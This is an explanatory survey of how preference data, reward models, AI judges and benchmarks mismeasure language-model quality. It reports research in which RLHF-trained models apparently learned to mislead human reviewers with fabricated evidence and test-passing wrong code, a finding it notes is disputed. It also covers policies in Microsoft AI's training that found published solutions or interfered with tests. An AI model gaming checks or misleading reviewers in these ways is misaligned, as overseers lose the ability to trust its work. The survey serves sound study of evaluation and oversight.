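Suppose a share $m$ of raters prefer the more popular of two responses. Two raters picked at random agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and a reward model that always predicts the more popular response matches a randomly chosen rater with probability $m$.

If every comparison is equally hard, 73% agreement implies that $m$ is about 0.84, so the best possible reward model would predict 84% of choices. But if raters are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, and no model could predict more than 73% of their choices. The maximum accuracy therefore lies between 73% and 84%. For 80% agreement, it lies between 80% and 89%. InstructGPT's reward model reached 72.4%, which could be anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 11 points below the maximum, given only the agreement rate.

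An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. In *TaP*, agreement between a person and an AI judge reached 90%. A judge could come close to this figure by always picking the response most people prefer, even if that response is wrong.

Random mistakes mainly make preference data more expensive, because adding raters reduces them. If three raters each pick the better response 84% of the time, independently, their majority is right 93% of the time. Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Suppose some feature raises a response's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%. A policy fully optimised with InstructGPT's KL penalty would then produce that response about 170,000 times as often as one without the feature that was equally likely before the optimisation. Even well short of that optimum, a bias of a few percentage points can do more damage than much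 larger random disagreement.

### Preference for agreeable answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports biases of about that size. Sycophancy here means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a false belief. The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. They then used the features to predict which response the rater had chosen.

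A single feature of a response changed the probability that raters preferred it by up to about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

In a second test, crowdworkers chose between a helpful correction of a misconception and a persuasive answer that endorsed it. Five people judged each of 266 pairs without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. When they chose the persuasive answer, it was probably because they couldn't tell which answer was true. Flattery doesn't explain those choices, since the crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by choosing each persuasive answer as the best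 of 4,096.

Researchers at Meta have since questioned how far human preferences explain sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is appropriate when the user is right. They used an AI judge to grade how much responses agreed with the user in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of responses; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

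| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The gap in the last column is the share of preferred responses that were more agreeable minus the share that were less agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the overall preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This corrects the claim that raters generally reward flattery, but it doesn't reverse the earlier finding. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and RL could amplify this preference considerably. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points for valid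 factual claims and larger for invalid moral ones.

Community Alignment suggests that developers can largely avoid the bias by collecting preferences differently. However, the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and raters, so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

### Preference for assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

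| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference, because the crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up and, in a related experiment, rated a deliberately mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts aren't fully independent.

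Factual errors also lowered overall quality scores much less than needless refusals did. When human raters see no difference in accuracy between two models, as in Microsoft AI's comparison with Sonnet 4.6, they may have missed the errors.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This could mean that raters reward confidence, or that good answers sound more confident. The models date from 2023, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models.

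### The dispute over whether training misleads raters

A policy trained on human preferences could learn to make wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that this happened in two kinds of task. For questions about a long passage, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that reviewers approved:

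| Task | Reward used in training | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model trained on Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models barely improved at the tasks themselves. In the reading task, the model fabricated more convincing evidence. In the programming task, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test the reviewers wrote.

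These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. They corrected one experiment and found no support for the original claims. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they acknowledge that their evidence isn't comprehensive. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

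The increases in the table are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary training does. The figures from before RL depend much less on the disputed code. They are worrying on their own, because even experienced reviewers who were paid more for correct verdicts approved 30% to 47% of wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues add that a developer's staff who spot-check a model could be misled in the same way. Reading outputs catches crude tricks, such as the invented policies that fooled the AI judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but it is less reliable for catching a wrong answer that takes an hour to refute.

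### Rubrics and preferences from the same lawyers

Yang and colleagues tested whether rubric scoring or pairwise comparison makes better use of experts. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause, at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, alternated between the methods, scoring three responses against an expert-written rubric on one task and comparing three responses in pairs on the next. Both methods therefore covered the same tasks and used the same pool of lawyers, but no lawyer used both on the same task.

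| Measure | Rubric scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Intended better response came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling judgements | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rank correlation for comparisons is high because pooling reduces random error. The study collected about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task. If each comparison is independently right 67% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped rubric scores less, since two responses of different quality earned the same points on a criterion about three quarters of the time.

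However, the response intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, the researchers replaced the weaker response in some pairs with a new version longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs, and the share of choices favouring the excellent response fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If being longer helps a response as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent response about 57% of the time had the lengths been equal. Length would then account for about two thirds of the original advantage over chance. The 57% is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, although the researchers didn't test how length affects lawyers' rubric scores. The longer replacements may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to prefer some of them.

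Comparisons are clearly faster, but the study doesn't establish that they measure legal quality better. A reward model trained on these preferences would probably learn to score longer answers higher. With a rubric, the developer can at least see which criteria earned the points, so a faulty criterion is easier to find and change.

### Annotators who use language models

Developers value human labels partly because people make different mistakes from AI judges. That advantage shrinks if annotators ask a language model for the answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, including 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that less experienced researchers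 had missed some cases.

Velutharambath and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In another, 34% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform, said they used the models for open-ended questions. To detect such use, researchers mostly relied on an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Warning participants and blocking copy-and-paste can reduce the practice but don't end it. Nine respondents reported using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

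These figures concern written answers, so they apply most directly to demonstrations, rubrics and explanations. They don't measure how many annotators use a model to choose between two responses. Clicking on a preference takes little effort, so annotators have less reason to use a model, but a click also has no writing style that could show they used one.

When human raters copy an AI judge's answers, the judge can look more reliable than it is. Suppose unaided raters agree with a judge 75% of the time, and a third of raters secretly copy its verdict. The measured agreement rises to $\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.75 \approx 83\%$, although the judge hasn't improved. The copied verdicts also repeat the judge's mistakes, so a developer who combines the human ratings with the judge's verdicts partly counts the judge twice.

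### Better raters, better instructions and AI assistance

Hiring better raters can help, sometimes at little extra cost. In a small pilot for *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, local students were right 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The students cost $68.75 per 100 examples, less than the crowdworkers' effective price. Expertise also has limits. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study often disagreed, and their choices tracked the length of the responses.

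Clearer instructions reduce confusion about what counts as good, but they don't remove disagreement. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared responses using a written criterion for each example, and the researchers still removed 15% of the samples because the students couldn't agree. Instructions can also create a bias, as OpenAI may have done when it told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility.

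Studies of AI assistance have produced some encouraging results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of labelling preferences with a trusted set of human labels. An AI judge guided by human curation and relevant examples matched these labels more often than people alone or an AI judge alone. But because the trusted labels came from people, a high match rate can't show that the method catches errors those people would also make. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind reviewers most need help with.

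The form of assistance probably matters. When an assistant recommends a verdict, reviewers may copy it, which makes their judgments less independent, just as when annotators secretly consult a model. When an assistant finds a source or runs a test, reviewers have something to check, although they still have to notice if the assistant looked in the wrong place.

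## Measurements of automated scoring

An automated scorer can grade every rollout, which no team of raters could do, so its mistakes can affect every update. To measure a scorer, researchers usually give it responses whose relative quality they already know and count how often it ranks the better one first. RewardBench, an early test, uses pairs of responses. Its successor, RewardBench 2, mostly has the scorer pick the best of four responses, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%. JudgeBench tests AI judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

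The scores vary greatly with the kind of task. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, report these accuracies for three judges, the last of which is an open model trained to reason before it chooses:

| Judge | RewardBench: chat | RewardBench: hard chat | RewardBench 2: staying on topic | RewardBench 2: precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 38.8% |
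| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.0% | 83.3% | 84.1% | 57.5% |
| RM-R1, 32 billion parameters | 95.3% | 80.3% | 84.2% | 33.1% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models probably do better. The first column alone makes all three look nearly perfect, but they did worst on precise instructions, many of which a simple program can check.

### Reward models prefer polish

Answer length makes reward models hard to test, because a model that prefers a bad answer may only be preferring a longer one. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) controlled for length. Two attorneys prepared sound answers to questions about law, policy and compliance, and a language model rewrote each one to contain a single kind of flaw at almost the same length. Similar pairs from an existing test brought the total to 1,203. Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, preferred the sound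 answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the held-out pairs.

Some models made errors much more often on particular flaws. When the flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model preferred the sound answer only 21% of the time. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, seems to have rewarded caveats too much, since the policy trained with it hedged too often.

Style had a larger effect. The researchers also tested the models on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a plain, correct response with a wrong one that has more detail and formatting. On chat questions, seven of the eight models picked the correct response only 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

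Within one model family, accuracy on the researchers' own pairs rose from 70% at 1.8 billion parameters to 80% at 20 billion. But a model from another family reached 83% with 3 billion, so accuracy doesn't depend on size alone.

A developer can partly repair a reward model without retraining it. The final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last layer. Liu, Bo and colleagues measured how those numbers differed between sound and flawed answers in pairs that the model had ranked wrongly, then adjusted the weights to ignore that difference. Accuracy on the targeted flaws rose by 21.1 percentage points on average. However, the method needs examples of each flaw, and three of the eight models got slightly worse at detecting flaws it didn't target.

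### Position and self-preference in AI judges

AI judges that compare two responses tend to favour one position. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli gave nine judges 1,000 pairs from RewardBench in random order, with instructions meant to prevent this bias. All nine still leaned towards the response labelled A.

Having the judge compare each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed, largely solves the problem of position bias. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compare each response with a baseline in both orders and average the two verdicts. A judge that always picks the first response then gives every response 0.5, which provides no training signal but doesn't favor the wrong responses. This method requires twice as many calls to the judge.

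Evidence is mixed on whether judge models favour related models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models, which often overstated the accuracy of models from the same company as the one that supplied the key. *Remembered as Brief* (2026), which measures whether chatbots leave out critical information for users who like short answers, found no such favouritism. One judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, marked 62% of critical items as present in answers from the related model GPT-6 Luna, while a judge from the Qwen family marked 82%. This 20-point gap between the judges was the widest for any model tested, so GPT-5.6 Luna was, if anything, stricter in marking the related model.

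Both findings can be right. A judge model needs little knowledge of its own to check whether a statement appears in a text, but to decide whether an answer is true it relies on what it learned in training, and related models may have learned the same falsehoods.

### When a good correlation hides bad choices

Developers often validate a judge by correlating its scores with reference scores across many prompts. But RL and best-of-n selection depend on how the judge ranks responses to the same prompt.

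A judge's scores can correlate closely with the true scores even if the judge is bad at picking the better of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the responses to an easy prompt deserve 0.92 and 0.88, and those to a hard prompt deserve 0.32 and 0.28. A judge that swaps the two scores within each prompt has a correlation of 0.99 with the true scores, yet it picks the worse response both times. The correlation is high only because the judge gives the responses to the easy prompt higher scores than the responses to the hard one.

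Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate responses from Llama models, with reference scores supplied in the dataset. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg selected the one with the highest score. He measured the benefit as

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar q_{\text{chosen}} - \bar q_{\text{chance}}}{\bar q_{\text{top}} - \bar q_{\text{chance}}}$$

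where the three averages are the reference scores of the responses the judge chose, of responses picked at random, and of the best response to each prompt. Choosing at random gives 0% and always choosing the best gives 100%.

GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 within prompts. Recovery was 21.0%. The judge picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

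Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These shares imply that about 0.41 of the overall 0.47 came from agreement about prompts, and only 0.06 from agreement about which response was better.

On a smaller sample of 500 prompts, four of five other judges also recovered less than half of the possible gain:

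| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Easy examples can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the original candidates. Rescaling the scores to fit the reference scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges but left recovery almost unchanged, because it preserved the order of the responses.

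Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of pairs tied. On 7,000 pairs, having it compare the two responses directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores when Landesberg had judges compare every pair among four candidates and accounted for the number of tokens used.

The reference scores are themselves a proxy for quality, and Landesberg tested selection rather than training. But GRPO, like selection, relies on differences between responses to the same prompt, so a judge that ranks those responses poorly should give it a poor training signal.

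### Exact checks have loopholes and errors

An exact check avoids most of these biases, but a policy can pass it without doing the task. While training MAI-Thinking-1 on software engineering, Microsoft AI used a language model to monitor rollouts, and people reviewed those it flagged. They found three kinds of exploit:

| Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|
| Finding the published solution online | Switch off internet access, or allow only what the task needs |
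| Finding the solution in the code's stored history | Delete everything recorded after the task's starting point |
| Interfering with the tests | Restore altered test files before grading, hide the new tests until then, and monitor rollouts |

The first two repairs prevent the policy from accessing the answer, so they should work even as the policy becomes more capable. The third is less secure. Microsoft AI says some ways of interfering with tests are hard to prevent, and it keeps strengthening its defences. A monitor also finds only the exploits it can recognise, so there may have been others.

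Automated checks can be faulty even when the model being trained doesn't exploit them. Of 4.87 million candidate coding problems, only 265,617 (5.5%) yielded a working environment whose tests reliably rejected the unedited code and accepted the known solution. Many environments described the problem so vaguely that only the hidden tests specified what the program should do. A sensible solution could fail those tests, so Microsoft AI had an AI agent rewrite the descriptions.

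Science and maths problems can have wrong reference answers. To filter these out, Microsoft AI took problems where its strongest model seldom reached the reference answer and showed a judge both the reference answer and the model's most common answer, in random order. The company dropped the problem if the judge preferred the model's answer. This removes faulty problems, but also sound ones where the model and the judge share a misconception, which the model could have learned a lot from.

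### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues measured how often language models share misconceptions. They took pairs of models, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. The data came from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
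| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Measuring agreement only on shared failures matters because two accurate models will agree on most questions by both being right. An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 160 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

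Kim and colleagues then used regression to find out which pairs of models agree most when both are wrong. These are the estimated effects in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | Not available | +7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.5 | +5.0 |

More accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies share about 60% of their wrong answers, and two models one standard deviation more accurate share about 74%. In *Great Models Think Alike* (2025), Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different measure, which according to Kim and colleagues adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues also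 studied AI judges' bias towards models similar to themselves.

Faulty answer keys could exaggerate this trend. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions and were judged against human ratings instead of an answer key. Human ratings are subjective, so this result doesn't settle whether faulty keys exaggerate the trend.

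Models from different companies can be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

A judge model can inflate another model's score when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks a response as correct when it matches its own answer. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including 55 that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. The judge accepts those 9 answers along with the 55 correct ones, so it gives the weaker model 64 points instead of 60.

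Suppose a stronger model answers 90 questions correctly, 75 of which the judge also gets right. Both get 5 questions wrong, but they give the same wrong answer on 3 of them, so the judge marks only 78 of the model's answers as correct. The judge marks 15 correct answers as wrong, and RL with this judge as the reward would train the policy to stop giving them. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

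### What a larger panel adds

The effective number of votes, or how many independent judges would be equally reliable, is small for every panel below:

| Panel | Task | Effective votes | Panel compared with its best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 families | Whether one sentence follows from another | 2.2 to 2.4 | 0.2 points better, 6.5 points worse |
| The same 9 judges | Choosing the more plausible explanation | 2.5 | 2.5 points worse |
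| The same 9 judges | RewardBench pairs | 2.0 | 2.8 points worse |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | Product labels | 2.6 | Better |

The first three rows come from Kohli, and the last comes from *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops. A panel can be less accurate than its best member because weaker judges that make similar errors can outvote that member. But a developer needs a set of known correct answers to find out which judge is best, and without one a panel may still be the safer choice.

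Unanimous agreement among automated judges is weaker evidence that they are right than it appears. On one dataset, Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of these items are ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a few errors may be reasonable readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Samples of ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8.

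Choosing judges from different model families helps, but how much is uncertain. In *SynthAVE*, judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. In Kohli's main test the figures were about 0.44 and 0.39, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates statistically, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent judges would have achieved.

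Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't solve this. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on similar tasks. Changing the panel's membership worked better, because several of the strongest judges had been making the same mistakes. The researchers started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, all ranked in the top six for accuracy, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, and by the researchers' measure their errors were 25% to 56% more diverse.

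These gains are real but small. Afrin and Shihab proved that finding an error every judge shares still requires evidence from outside the panel.

### Whether rubrics help

Rubrics might reduce errors by replacing one vague judgement with several specific ones. Jiang and colleagues' results show that this depends on how a developer uses them. They had one language model write a rubric for each prompt and another apply it:

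| Method | Average over ten tests | RewardBench: chat | RewardBench 2: precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 64.9% | 89.6% | 13.2% |
| Rubric, comparing two responses | 71.3% | 79.6% | 42.5% |
| Rubric, scoring each response alone | 42.1% | 51.7% | 14.8% |

The rubric helped the judge most with precise instructions, which divide naturally into separate requirements, but made it worse at judging ordinary chat. Scoring each response alone did badly, at least partly because it produced ties. For example, two responses that each meet four of five equally weighted criteria both score 0.8.

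Two papers from 2026 train the rubric writer and the judge instead of only prompting them. The method of Xu, Liu and colleagues works like this:

1. Both models, which start as copies of Qwen3-8B, learn by SFT from existing rubrics and judgements.
2. The judge trains with RL while the rubric writer stays fixed. It earns a reward when it picks the response that the preference data marks as better.
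3. The rubric writer trains while the judge stays fixed. It earns a reward when its rubric leads the judge to that same response.
4. The two kinds of training alternate.

Xu, Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.7% on reward-modelling benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues adapted the approach to score each response separately, and report a 3.0% gain over strong baselines. To avoid ties, they replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". A 95% probability of "true" gives a score of 0.90, and a 60% probability gives 0.20. The papers share six authors, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

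Breaking ties helps only if the judge's confidence reflects quality. When Landesberg used response length to adjust judges' scores, recovery rose by 2.6 points because fewer scores tied. But among pairs that no longer tied, the rate at which judges picked the better response fell by 3.7 points.

Both papers also test a majority vote of five runs of the same trained model. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 between judges in the same family, which makes five judges equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. Repeated runs of one model are probably even more correlated, so the vote should remove chance variation between runs but leave most of the model's biases in place.

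Two judges can also interpret the same rubric differently. In *Remembered as Brief*, two judges graded 39,195 items on a three-grade scale using identical criteria. They gave the same grade 78% of the time, for a kappa of 0.60. They agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer disclosed that it had left something out, but kappa was only 0.25 because most of that agreement would have arisen by chance. The study therefore counted an omission only when both judges found it, which removes mistakes that one judge makes alone but misses some real omissions.

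Training can't make a rubric better than the preferences it is based on. The model that writes the rubric is rewarded whenever the judge picks the answer that raters preferred, even if the criteria are poor. If raters preferred longer answers, a criterion such as "explains each point in detail" would predict their choices well, and training would reinforce it. Jiang and colleagues penalise long or repetitive rubrics, but this doesn't prevent a short rubric from favouring long answers.

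## Measurements of benchmarks and safety tests

Developers use benchmarks to rate language models, reward models and AI judges. A benchmark can therefore shape a language model even if none of its questions appear in the training data. A team tries several data mixtures, learning rates and stopping points, then keeps whichever scores highest, as the Olmo team did with its pretraining data. Each of these choices moves the final model towards whatever earns a high score on the benchmark.

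### How choosing the best checkpoint inflates a score

Suppose a developer has several checkpoints that would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and tests each one on 500 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/500} \approx 2.05$ percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will average:

| Checkpoints tested | Average of the highest score | True accuracy |
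|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 5 | 72.4% | 70% |
| 20 | 73.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 75.1% | 70% |

Smith and Winkler called this the optimiser's curse. The effect is smaller for checkpoints from one training run because they tend to miss the same questions. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, testing 20 checkpoints inflates the best score by 2.7 points instead of 3.8.

Real checkpoints also differ in true accuracy. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest scorer of 20 beats the average by 4.3 points, of which only 0.8 is real and the rest is luck. Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible because it gains 0.8 points, but reporting that score is a mistake. Testing the winner on 500 new questions would give a score not inflated by selection.

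New questions of the same kind won't reveal that a benchmark rewards something other than quality. A checkpoint chosen because graders like long answers will keep writing long answers and will still score well on the new questions.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Both problems appear in the dispute over Chatbot Arena, whose operator, LMArena, ranks models by applying the Bradley–Terry model to public votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of the Arena's contests between anonymous models and found that some developers tested many unreleased variants without having to publish the scores. They counted 10 private models from Google and 27 from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

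Two identical copies of a Cohere model, submitted to test how much luck could affect the rankings, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from chance. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena says that such figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 variants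 and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. On the usual Elo scale, an 11-point lead means winning 51.6% of contests.

New votes remove luck, but they don't remove the advantage of a variant that pleases Arena voters without being more useful elsewhere. To test whether developers could train for this advantage, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Arena-Hard's results correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation is across existing models, and a model tuned for Arena-Hard might not also do well on the Arena.

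Llama 4 is better evidence because people voted on its answers. Meta submitted an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model to LMArena, where it ranked second. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, and the standard version of Maverick later ranked 32nd. The experimental version wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality because scores on the leaderboard are close together, but the published rank was for a different model from the standard one.

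Meta denied having trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

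LMArena says that any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label the released model's score provisional until that model collected 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. The programmer Simon Willison argues that the unpublished scores would show how well a developer builds useful models, for example by distinguishing a developer that needed 27 attempts to reach second place from one that needed a single attempt.

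### Broken tests and leaked answers

Three audits from 2026 examined benchmarks with exact checks. Their percentages aren't directly comparable, because the reviewers looked at different shares of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | What reviewers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, all ones that a strong model often failed | At least 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
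| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, flagged by software | About 30% of the 731 estimated broken |
| FrontierMath | The full set of problems, with help from AI | Errors addressed in 42% |

To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 bug-fixing problems from the original SWE-bench, all from public Python projects, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a later review, in which at least six engineers checked each problem that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. In 35.5% of these problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests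 checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model could solve none of them without inside knowledge, the highest score it could reach without that knowledge would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points. In its reasoning on one problem, the model recalled which software version had introduced a particular parameter. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the problem description didn't mention it.

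To look for such contamination more widely, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions, and 15 turns per problem to try to get the answer from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. This is strong evidence that the models were trained on those tasks, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. The audit examined only problems that o3 often failed, so it could easily have missed tests that accept wrong solutions.

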